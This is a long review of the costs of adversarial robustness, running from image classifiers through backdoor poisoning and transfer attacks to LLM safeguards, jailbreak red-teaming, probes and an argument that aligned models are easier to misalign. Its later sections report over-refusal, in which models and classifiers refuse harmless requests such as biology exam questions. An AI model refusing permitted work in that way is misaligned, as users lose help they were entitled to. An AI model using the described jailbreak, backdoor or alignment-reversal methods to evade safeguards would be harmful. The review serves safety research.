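Average accuracy can hide large differences between classes. In *To Be Robust or to Be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class. The network correctly classified 93% of unaltered cars but only 65% of unaltered cats. Under an 8-level attack, it correctly classified 67% of cars and 17% of cats. The differences between classes were smaller with ordinary training on the same images.

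They explain the effect with two classes, one harder to recognise than the other. In a one-dimensional version, suppose the easy class is normally distributed around −3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class around +3 with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier is a single cut-off. With no attacker, the cut-off that makes the fewest errors is −0.78, which misclassifies 1.3% of the easy class and 3.0% of the hard class.

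If an attacker can move any input by 2, the two centres are at −1 and +1 in the worst case, and the curves overlap heavily. The cut-off with the fewest errors under attack is at +0.24, closer to the hard class's centre, because the easy class is so tightly packed that protecting it prevents more errors. On unaltered inputs, this cut-off misclassifies 0.06% of the easy class and 8.4% of the hard one. The average error on unaltered inputs doubles, entirely because of the hard class, since the easy class's error falls.

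*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews other explanations for the wider gaps, including biases a network learns in earlier training and differences in how features are distributed across groups. Where the classes correspond to groups of people, Cresswell considers the wider gap more serious than the drop in average accuracy.

The usual remedy is to give errors on the weak classes more weight during training. Xu and colleagues combine this with larger training budgets for those classes, which pushes the boundary further away from them. Their method improved performance on the worst class but somewhat lowered the average. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) reports another study in which adjusting the weights class by class also harmed overall performance.

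The one-dimensional example has the same trade-off. Under attack, the cut-off at +0.24 misclassifies 11% of the easy class and 35% of the hard one, an average of 23%. Moving it to −0.33 makes both rates 25%, which raises the average robust error by about 2 points. The clean error of the hard class falls from 8.4% to 4.8%, so that class regains some of the accuracy it lost through adversarial training.

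## Does hardening against one attack increase exposure to others?

A real attacker is not limited to the small per-pixel changes that a network was hardened against. Testing whether hardening increased exposure to another attack requires a comparison with an undefended network, because a hardened network may resist that attack poorly but still better than an undefended one.

### Changes that alter what an image shows

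An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's prediction without changing the true class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied the reverse case, which they call an invariance adversarial example. A small change to the image changes the class people would assign to it, but the model's prediction stays the same. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but overly robust networks still classify it as a 3.

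The conflict comes from how a budget measures change. Suppose the smallest edit that turns a particular 3 into a 5 changes no pixel by more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a smudge that changes some pixels by 0.4 leaves the 3 readable. A network that is robust up to 0.35 must call the new 5 a 3. Lowering the budget to 0.25 removes that requirement but gives no guarantee against the smudge. No single budget handles both changes, because the harmless one is larger by this measure.

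A better measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the classification task itself. If a measure always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

In a test of real networks on MNIST, an automated search altered 100 test digits, and 40 people labelled the results. With a budget of 0.4, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37 of the 100 images. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand within the same budget, and 88% of those changed class.

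One of the networks had a robustness certificate, which guaranteed the right answer on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. The network gave the original label to 96% of the automatically altered images, but it agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof behind the certificate is correct, but the guarantee of a right answer depends on the false assumption that a change of up to 0.4 never alters the digit.

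With a budget of 0.3, the automated search changed people's answers for 21 images. An undefended network agreed with people on seven of these, and a PGD-trained network on none. The sample is tiny, but every robust network in the comparison agreed with people less often than the undefended one at both search budgets, and agreement fell as the training budget rose.

The argument about distances proves that a network must make such errors if its budget is large enough to change the class. It doesn't explain why networks trained with budgets below 0.1 also did worse than the undefended one. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that MNIST is part of the cause. The number of bright pixels, for example, helps to identify an 8 in this tidy dataset and survives large changes, but people don't recognise an 8 that way. When the researchers trained networks on digits that had been slightly rotated and shifted,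 the networks agreed with people more often, though those trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

MNIST budgets are much larger than the 8 levels out of 255 (about 0.03) used for photographs. The problem is milder for photographs, but it already occurs at 8 levels, where Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid images on CIFAR-10.

### Changes measured in another way

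The usual constraint on an attack limits the largest change to any entry of the input, $\|\delta\|_\infty$. Another common constraint limits the sum of the absolute changes, $\|\delta\|_1$, which lets an attacker make large changes to a few pixels. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that in some tasks no classifier can resist both kinds of attack.

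Their proof uses the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one reliable feature and 10,000 weak ones. As before, an attacker who may change every entry by 0.06 can reverse the lean of the weak features but can't flip the reliable one. An attacker whose changes may total 2 across all entries can flip the reliable feature, but spreading those changes over the weak features moves their average by only 0.0002.

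| Classifier | Accuracy, 0.06 per entry | Accuracy, total change of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the reliable feature only | 95% | 0% |
| Averages the weak features | 0.13% | 99.86% |

No way of combining the features protects against both attacks. Suppose one attack reverses the weak features of an input with label +1, and the other flips the reliable feature of an input with label −1. Both inputs now have a reliable feature that usually reads +1 and weak features that lean towards −1, and they are statistically identical. If a classifier answers "+1" to such inputs with probability $q$, it errs on the first kind with probability $1-q$ and on the second with probability $q$. The same holds with the labels swapped, so the error rates under the two attacks add up to at least 100%. A classifier that always answers "+1" also achieves this minimum.

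In this task, the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy disappeared when the reliable feature was always right. The conflict between robustness to different attacks remains even then, because the argument works for any $p$. But the task is artificial, and Tramèr and Boneh say that such simple distributions are not necessarily evidence about real data.

They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of attack. One could change each of an image's 3,072 entries by up to 4 levels out of 255. The other could change them by up to 2,000 levels in total, enough to move nearly eight entries across their whole range.

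| Training | Robust accuracy, 4 levels per entry | Robust accuracy, 2,000 levels in total | Attacker picks the worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against the per-entry attack | 71.0% | about 19% | 16.4% |
| Against the total-change attack | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |

Training against one attack gave some protection against the other, so hardening didn't increase exposure here. If the two kinds of robustness were fully compatible, a network trained on both should withstand whichever attack an adversary chose on 66.2% of images, but the best network did so on only 61.1%. That network classified its training data perfectly, which suggests that it had memorised examples, so more data might narrow the gap.

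The results on MNIST were much worse, partly because of gradient masking. Most MNIST pixels are exactly 0, so a network can resist per-pixel changes of up to 0.3 by learning to ignore values below about 0.3. Pushing a single pixel past that threshold might fool the network, but the gradient is zero below it, so gradient-based attacks have no direction to follow. During training against several attacks at once, the gradient-based attacks that concentrate their changes therefore rarely succeeded, and the network appeared robust to them. Attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to about 50%.

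A model protected against two attacks separately may not be protected against a mixture of them. One CIFAR-10 network, trained against both small pixel changes and small rotations and shifts, had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose between the two, and 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both.

### Revealing who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training set. If a hospital trained the model on its patients' records, the answer may reveal that a certain person was treated there. In the simplest version, the attacker guesses "member" when the model's confidence in the correct label exceeds a threshold, because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. When half of the records are members, random guessing is right 50% of the time.

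Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, ran such attacks on hardened and ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, their best attack was right 57.4% of the time for an ordinary network and 75.7% for one trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues. The attacker's advantage over random guessing, which is right 50% of the time, was about 3.5 times as large for the hardened network. These are worst-case figures, since Song and colleagues picked the threshold that worked best. A real attacker would have to estimate it, for example by training similar models.

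Adversarial training makes the network's answers stable around its training images, but this stability carries over poorly to new images. Under attack, the hardened network correctly classified 96.1% of its training images but only 46.6% of test images. An attacker can use this difference to infer whether an image was in the training set by altering it with PGD and checking whether the network's confidence stays high.

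Networks trained with a larger budget leaked more. The best attack was right 66.5% of the time for a network trained at 2 levels, 72.4% at 4 levels and 75.7% at 8. It also worked much better on some classes than on others. A stronger version, fitted separately to each class, was right 90.6% of the time for cats and 68.9% for cars. Xu and colleagues also found a large difference in robust accuracy between these two classes.

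But the leak follows the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images more closely than robustness itself. The TRADES network in the same experiment was as robust on test images (46.5%) as the Mądry network, yet the best attack on it was right only 67.1% of the time. Its robust accuracy on training images was lower, at 76.1%, so training images were harder to tell apart from test images.

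On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, networks trained with three methods that provide robustness certificates leaked less than an ordinarily trained network. The attacks were right at most 52.7% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the undefended network. The certified networks fitted their training data badly, so there was little memorisation to detect. When Song and colleagues used one of the methods on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set, which it could fit, the resulting network leaked more than an ordinary one.

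There is no proof here of a link between robustness and leakage, and a method that was equally robust on training and test images would give this kind of attack much less information to exploit. The extra data that raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may therefore help privacy too, although these experiments didn't test that.

Differential privacy, the usual protection for training data, limits how much any single record can influence a model, typically by clipping each example's gradient and adding noise during training. Cresswell reports that models trained this way tend to be less robust to adversarial examples, because the clipping and noise slow training and make the boundaries between classes less smooth.

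### Backdoors in the training data

Someone who can tamper with the training data may be able to plant a backdoor. Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), tested a discreet version that adds a small pattern to some training images of one class and leaves every label correct. If the network learns to associate the pattern with that class, it will assign the class to any image containing the pattern.

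| Dataset | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% |

Weng and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes a network rely less on non-robust features and more on ones that small changes can't erase. A visible pattern that always comes with the same label is a strong feature of that kind. They support this with maps of the pixels that most affect the network's answer. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a trigger they describe as non-robust also worked better on hardened networks. That trigger only removes the blue from a small patch, and its success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 33.5% to 72.4%.

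The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and the published meta-review suggests a narrower description, that robust models are more likely to pick up triggers that agree with the class label. This leaves room for the opposite result under other conditions, which other researchers have found. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), the backdoor worked every time on ordinarily trained networks at all four levels of poisoning, but at most 5% of the time on adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks' error on the poisoned training set rose to 33% at the heaviest level, while their error on clean test data never passed 6%. They had apparently learned the task without fitting the poisoned examples.

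The kind of change used in training also matters. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that training against small spatial distortions gave notable protection against common backdoors that use a patch as the trigger. The journal version adds that the usual kinds of adversarial training work only against certain triggers.

Networks can have trigger patterns that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched for them in adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Training against larger perturbations did not steadily increase protection. The patterns found by one search method worked 20% of the time on a network trained against perturbations of up to 1.0, measured as straight-line distance, and 60% of the time on one trained against perturbations of up to 3.0.

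The extra exposure that Weng and colleagues measured mainly concerns attackers who can't change labels. Attackers who can mislabel images hardly need a hardened target, because in the same tests they planted a simple trigger in ordinary networks with 98% to 100% success. Backdoors may also be easier to remove from hardened networks. One defence reconstructs the likely trigger and retrains the network to ignore it. Against a more complex trigger on CIFAR-10, it cut the backdoor's success from 92.7% to 1.2% in a hardened network, but only from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinary one. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the ordinary network's training data had wrong labels and the hardened network's did not.

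### Attacks prepared on a hardened model

Hardening one model can also put other models at risk, because an attacker can use it as the surrogate in a transfer attack. Transfer attacks are hardest when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) made surrogates slightly robust by training them against only very small changes to their inputs. Attacks prepared on these surrogates were much better at producing a chosen wrong answer in other networks than attacks prepared on ordinary surrogates. This held even between convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and vision transformers, which relate patches of the image to one another.

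In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) studied attacks that aim for any wrong answer. They adversarially trained 36 convolutional and transformer designs and took ordinary versions of the same designs from a public collection. Testing every pair would have required too much computation, so the transfer experiment used four small designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and a hardened version. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel by at most 16 levels out of 255. Each row of the table below averages 32 pairs of networks, except that the clean accuracies are averages over the eight targets.

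| Surrogate | Target | Target's clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened | Hardened | 64.3% | 13.16% | 51.2 |
| Hardened | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.58% | 51.7 |
| Ordinary | Hardened | 64.3% | 48.09% | 16.2 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.88% | 45.4 |

Awad and colleagues attribute the results to features that networks share. An ordinary network relies partly on fine textures that small changes can reverse. The easiest way to fool it is to alter those textures, but another network may not depend on the same ones. A hardened network has learned to ignore much of this detail, so an attack on it has to disturb larger, more meaningful parts of the picture, such as an animal's head or legs. Most other networks also use those parts, so the attack transfers to them.

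This account fits the relative success of the attacks. Attacks built on ordinary surrogates do the least damage to hardened targets, which do not use the features those attacks alter. Attacks built on hardened surrogates damage both kinds of target, because both use the larger features. The direct evidence is thinner, consisting of pictures that show which pixels influenced a few networks. In these, a hardened network was influenced by an ostrich's head, body and legs, and an ordinary one by its feathers and the background.

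The lowest number in the table, 13.16%, makes hardened networks look especially vulnerable to one another. But they started with lower clean accuracy, and attacks from hardened surrogates cost both kinds of target about 51 points. Under those attacks the hardened targets were 13.4 points less accurate than the ordinary ones, and on unaltered images they were already 14.0 points less accurate. At this budget, hardening gave the targets no protection against a hardened surrogate, but the attack did not widen the gap either. (Relative to where they started, the hardened targets did lose more: they kept a fifth of their clean accuracy, and the ordinary targets kept a third.)

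Against ordinary targets, attacks from a hardened surrogate lowered average accuracy by only 6.3 points more than attacks from an ordinary one. The ordinary version of the same surrogate did better in 5 of the 32 pairs, mostly when surrogate and target came from the same family of designs. The surrogate's design mattered at least as much as hardening. Attacks from an ordinary EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, left ordinary targets with 22.8% accuracy on average, lower than attacks from three of the four hardened surrogates did. Hardened surrogates had a large advantage only against hardened targets, where switching to one cut accuracy from 48.09% to 13.16%.

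The study's main weakness is that its transfer attack used changes of 16 levels, while the hardened networks had trained against changes of 2. A direct PGD attack at just 5 levels left the eight hardened targets with 6% to 13% accuracy, so at 16 they were hardly robust. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well attacks transfer within the budget that a target was trained for. The transfer test by Mądry and colleagues, which stayed within the training budget, left their CIFAR-10 network with 64.2% accuracy.

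A budget of 16 levels can also let an attack change an image's true class. Tramèr and colleagues cite an attack in which 16 levels were enough to make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is an ImageNet class. If attacks on hardened surrogates do alter the meaningful parts of a picture, they are the most likely to produce images that people would also misread. Awad and colleagues didn't have people check the altered images, so some of the apparent transfer may be answers that a person would also give.

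The result may also depend on how the networks were trained. To save computation, Awad and colleagues used free adversarial training, which reuses each gradient calculation to update both the attack and the network's weights. The resulting targets had only 30% to 41% robust accuracy at the perturbation budget used in their training. Networks trained more thoroughly, or with larger perturbation budgets, might make better or worse surrogates. The ordinary networks were pretrained with different recipes, so the two groups may differ in more than adversarial training. The 32 pairs in each row also use only four surrogate designs, so they amount to far fewer than 32 independent tests.

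The study shows that a lightly hardened network can be an effective surrogate for large attacks, which agrees with the earlier finding by Springer and colleagues. It doesn't prove that robust networks must share weaknesses. The extra risk falls mostly on the owners of other models. It doesn't depend on anyone publishing a hardened model, because an attacker with enough computing power can train her own, though a published one saves her that work.

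## What do attack-resistant safeguards cost in language models?

An image classifier's answer is right or wrong, but a language model can give away part of a forbidden answer, so a test of its robustness must define how much forbidden detail counts as a failure. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, first put each forbidden question to a model without safeguards and listed the key facts in its answers. An attack on the guarded model succeeds if its answer, scored against this list, earns at least half as many points as the unguarded model's answer. They worry most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field, because an amateur trying to build a weapon would need reliable help with many steps.

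In a language model, over-refusal takes the place of lost clean accuracy. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define one rate for each kind of error:

$$\text{over-refusal} = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmless request}), \qquad \text{harmful compliance} = P(\text{unsafe answer} \mid \text{harmful request}).$$

A model that refuses everything has no harmful compliance and 100% over-refusal, so either number means little without the other.

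### Training the model or screening its traffic

Developers have two main defences. The first is to train the model to refuse, by rewarding refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. This doesn't make the model more expensive to run. The second is to have separate classifiers read the requests, the answers or both, and block what they flag. A developer can retrain such a classifier without changing the main model and can choose the score at which it blocks. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes using both defences and also searching for abuse afterwards.

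Sharma and colleagues compared refusal training and classifiers on a sample of prompts that paid attackers had written. Refusal training helped little on these prompts, which extracted forbidden detail 16% of the time from a model with no safety training and 14% of the time from one trained to refuse. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The 16% rate is low, probably because attackers had often changed the questions so much that even a full answer was harmless.

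More thorough refusal training can make models reject harmless requests. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested one such method, Deep Alignment, and found that models trained with it often did so at double-digit rates. The paper's own method, which reads the model's internal signals instead, kept the rate near zero. The paper also notes that a separate guard model needs more time and memory as the conversation gets longer.

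### How often models refuse harmless requests

The best-known over-refusal benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, contain harmless prompts that look harmful. For example, Llama-3-8B refused an OR-Bench request for help with a website about debatable topics and freedom of speech. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) and used other language models to sort the answers into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. These are some of their OR-Bench results.

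| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (correlation −0.032). Qwen does better than Llama on both measures, and Llama does better than Airavata on both, so greater safety does not require a fixed increase in refusals.

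The models differ in training data and method, and a developer who simply makes one of them more cautious will still usually see over-refusal rise as harmful compliance falls. The harmful requests also came from a fixed list that nobody had tuned against each model. Qwen complied with 0.16% of them, but in the work-factor tests described earlier, simple templates broke a Qwen2.5 model of the same size on 94% of forbidden requests within ten queries. The harmful-compliance figures also varied substantially with the choice of judge, while the over-refusal figures were stable.

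As with image classes, an average can hide differences between groups. On ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. In another test, a similar model refused a prompt in which a user expressed pride in being Jewish.

Add-on defences can raise over-refusal much further. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), one such defence made a Gemma model refuse more than half of XSTest's safe prompts. The effect varied with the combination of defence and model, so a defence's results on one model are a poor guide to its results on another. XSTest's prompts are designed to provoke mistaken refusals, so refusal rates on it are also weak evidence of how often models refuse safe requests in everyday use. The best evidence of that comes from developers who can measure their own traffic.

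### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published the most detailed cost figures, all self-reported. Sharma and colleagues' system starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. A language model writes example requests and answers for each rule, and software creates variants by translating and paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreaks. Two classifiers then learn from the examples. One checks the request, and the other checks the answer as it is generated and stops it once the predicted harm passes a threshold.

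The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants attacked it for an estimated 4,720 hours, and none reported getting it to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for any product.

The team then added many more examples of harmless content, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model as the classifier. Under the same weapons rules, the improved system refused about 1.74% of traffic. It also stopped more of the sampled attacks, though none of them had been written to target it. A version limited to chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional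 Classifiers* acknowledges that a bug bounty against the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. It works in three steps:

1. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of signals that the guarded model computes anyway, scores every exchange as the answer appears.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the answer together with the request. About 5.5% of traffic reaches this step.
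3. The system blends the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe, and refuses only if the result is high enough.

Many false alarms from the probe are tolerable, because each one adds some computation and only a few end in a refusal. The probe itself also needs very little computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe uses about 377,000 FLOPs per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

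The comparison includes two intermediate systems. One uses a single large classifier that reads both sides of the exchange, and the other adds a smaller classifier in front of the large one. A "serious attack" is one that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious attacks found | Attackers' queries | Traffic refused |
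|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both sides | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in computing overhead. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model, down from 23.7%.

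Refusals fell by just under a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, on the like-for-like figures in the table. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is an increase in the refusal rate measured on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 of them, while the 0.05% is a share of all queries over a month.

The gain in robustness is probable but less certain. At the previous generation's rate, attackers would be expected to find 3.7 serious attacks in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. Bounties and questions also changed between some tests. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system. The ICLR conference accepted *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but the abstract on its site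 reports the two-stage system's 0.036% refusal rate, so reviewers may not have assessed the final version.

An attacker who gets past a safeguard may also end up with a much weaker model. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions without an attack, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of kinds that had evaded the older classifiers. The gap between those two scores suggests that better attacks would reduce accuracy less.

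A refusal rate of 0.05% can still burden a few users heavily. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole. If 1% of queries concerned chemistry or biology and all refusals were among them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of those queries were refused.

### Google's probes

Google DeepMind reached a similar design for a harder problem: detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which closely resemble requests from people who defend computer systems. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their best probe was about as accurate as full Gemini models used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

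They also combined the two with a pair of thresholds. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends anything in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8% of requests went to Gemini, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the error bars are wide. A setting that sent fewer requests to Gemini cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Gemini alone and still did better. These results are self-reported too. The error measure gives most weight to false alarms on harmless requests, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's refusal rates.

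Kramár and colleagues are more pessimistic about robustness, reporting that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their results don't contradict Anthropic's, because their probes read only the request, whereas Anthropic's system also reads the answer, and the two teams worked on different kinds of misuse. The results show that an accurate classifier that uses little compute isn't necessarily hard to attack.

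### What scale buys

If larger models were naturally more robust, developers would get some of this protection without extra work. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2025), a team led from the research organisation FAR.AI tested that idea on two families of models, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They mostly turned the models into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, which made a successful attack easy to define.

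Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against attacks. On film reviews, an attack fooled the smallest model in one family almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model more than fifty times the size of another was easier to fool. Larger chat models in the second family resisted jailbreaks better, but their developer had already given them safety training.

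Adversarial training worked at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Accuracy on unaltered text usually held steady or improved, unlike in most of the image experiments. Larger models needed fewer training examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation overall because each example takes more computation to process.

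Howe and colleagues then compared the two sides' spending. For each model size, they plotted the attack compute $A$ needed to succeed 2% of the time against the compute $D$ spent on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the points lie close to a line, which means that

$$A \approx kD^s.$$

If $s$ were 1, an attacker would have to double her spending each time the defender did. On the spam task, $s$ was below 1 for every model size. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, the attacker would have to spend only 41% more each time the defender doubled spending. But the lines for larger models lie higher, and if that trend continues, attackers of sufficiently large models would eventually have to spend more than defenders.

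That forecast extends well beyond the evidence, since the largest adversarially trained model had under 12 billion parameters. The comparison also concerns growth in compute, which the defender uses once for training but the attacker uses again on each input. Robustness didn't always carry over to new threats. When the attack placed its text in a very different part of the input, no model size reliably stayed robust.

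Another option is to spend more computation on each answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and more steps give them more chances to detect that an input conflicts with their instructions. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reviews an earlier study by Zaremba and colleagues in which longer reasoning drove the success rate of several text attacks towards zero. But altered images still fooled a reasoning model 39% of the time at the longest reasoning tested, down from 46%.

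McDonald and colleagues propose that extra reasoning helps only if the model can still follow instructions on the attacked input, which depends on its earlier training. They tested three image-reading models with no, some and extensive adversarial training. A white-box attack tried to make each model output a particular sentence, with and without an instruction to ignore text in the image. They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher the further the attack is from succeeding. After 300 steps, the loss in the most robust model was 12.4 without the instruction and 21.1 with it, compared with 7.0 and 7.2 in the middle model. In the model without adversarial training, the attack succeeded even with the instruction. Each result averages only two runs, but a separate test with a larger reasoning model gave a consistent result. Longer reasoning helped that model much more after the researchers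 hardened the part that processes images.

Reasoning therefore adds to adversarial training but can't replace it. Using it as a defence also takes a lot of compute when the task doesn't otherwise need reasoning. By the $2NL$ estimate, 2,000 tokens of reasoning followed by a 200-token answer take eleven times as much compute as the answer alone, whereas Anthropic's classifiers add about 1%.

### Does better alignment make misalignment easier?

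All these costs would be easier to accept if safety training reliably made models harder to misuse. West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, suggest that it may do the reverse. Alignment here means training a model to behave according to its developer's values, and to misalign a model is to turn it towards opposing ones. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A model can't know what is good without knowing what is bad, so alignment training sharpens its distinction between the two.
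2. The training also separates that distinction from everything else the model represents.
3. Once the distinction stands apart, an attacker can reverse it more easily without disturbing the model's other abilities.
4. So the better a model's alignment, the easier it may be to misalign.

The first premise is plausible, but models learn a great deal about harm before any safety training, so alignment training can at most refine that knowledge. Sharma and colleagues relied on that knowledge when they used models without safety training to write their examples of forbidden answers.

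There is good evidence that a model can represent the distinction separately from other information. Researchers have found "steering vectors", fixed lists of numbers that shift a model's behaviour along one trait, such as flattery, when added to its internal state. West and Aydin also cite work that traced refusal to a single direction in that state. The probes at Anthropic and Google are further evidence, because they use a weighted sum of internal signals, which could hardly identify harmful requests if those signals were mixed up with everything else. But none of this shows that better alignment makes the separation cleaner.

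The third premise depends on what "easier" means. Suppose one number inside a model measures how good its planned answer is, and the answer is harmful whenever the number is below 0. In a weakly aligned model, the number is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so 16% of answers are harmful without any attack. In a strongly aligned model, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is the same, so 0.13% are harmful. An attacker who subtracts 2 from the number makes 84% of the weakly aligned model's answers harmful, but only 16% of the strongly aligned model's. Subtracting 6 makes 99.9% of the strongly aligned model's answers harmful.

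An attacker with the weights can subtract as much as she likes, and the clear separation may make the reversal cleaner for her. If the attacker can only send text, and text produces only small shifts, the strongly aligned model is harder to misalign. For text attacks, West and Aydin cite theoretical work showing that a long enough prompt can amplify any remaining misalignment, and they report some evidence from the same work that a sharper distinction helps the attacker. *Safety Paradox* (2026) likewise reports that rigorous safety training made models more exploitable, though it calls deliberate reasoning a promising defence and didn't fully cover safeguards outside the model.

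In their third example, a second model rewrites the aligned model's answers to suit opposing values. The first model stays aligned throughout, so the example is better evidence that good text is useful to bad actors than that alignment is fragile.

Defenders also benefit from this separation, which the paradox leaves out. A probe detects the same distinction that an attacker would try to reverse, so a cleaner distinction should make the probe more accurate. Attackers also don't need to misalign a model that has had no safety training. In the earlier work-factor tests, jailbreaks succeeded against the Tulu base model on every request. West and Aydin's article is an opinion piece with no new experiments, and they ask others to formalise and test the idea. A direct test would train copies of one model to different degrees of alignment, then measure the smallest intervention that reverses each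 copy's alignment. Until someone runs that test, the paradox is a reason to protect the weights of aligned models, but it is weak evidence against aligning them.

### Is the conflict shrinking?

The burden of attack-resistant safeguards is probably falling for a fixed field of misuse. Better engineering cut the share of traffic refused under the same rules from 44% to 1.74% and later reduced the computation they needed, with no sign in the tests that robustness had suffered. But developers also keep extending their safeguards to new fields as models become more capable, and each new field brings its own false alarms.

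Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that pass flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that the company set these safeguards conservatively, that they sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they trigger in under 5% of sessions. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% reported for the earlier system, because a session can contain many queries and some of the triggers are justified. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that starting with a very broad biology classifier let the company give users access to the model in the meantime.

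A small outside test, which seconds0 published without peer review, illustrates what "very broad" meant before Anthropic revised the classifier in August. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, and Opus 4.8 answered all of them. The blocked questions included all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The sample is too small for a precise rate, and exam questions aren't typical traffic, but the results leave little doubt that the safeguards affected biology students and teachers much more than the average user.

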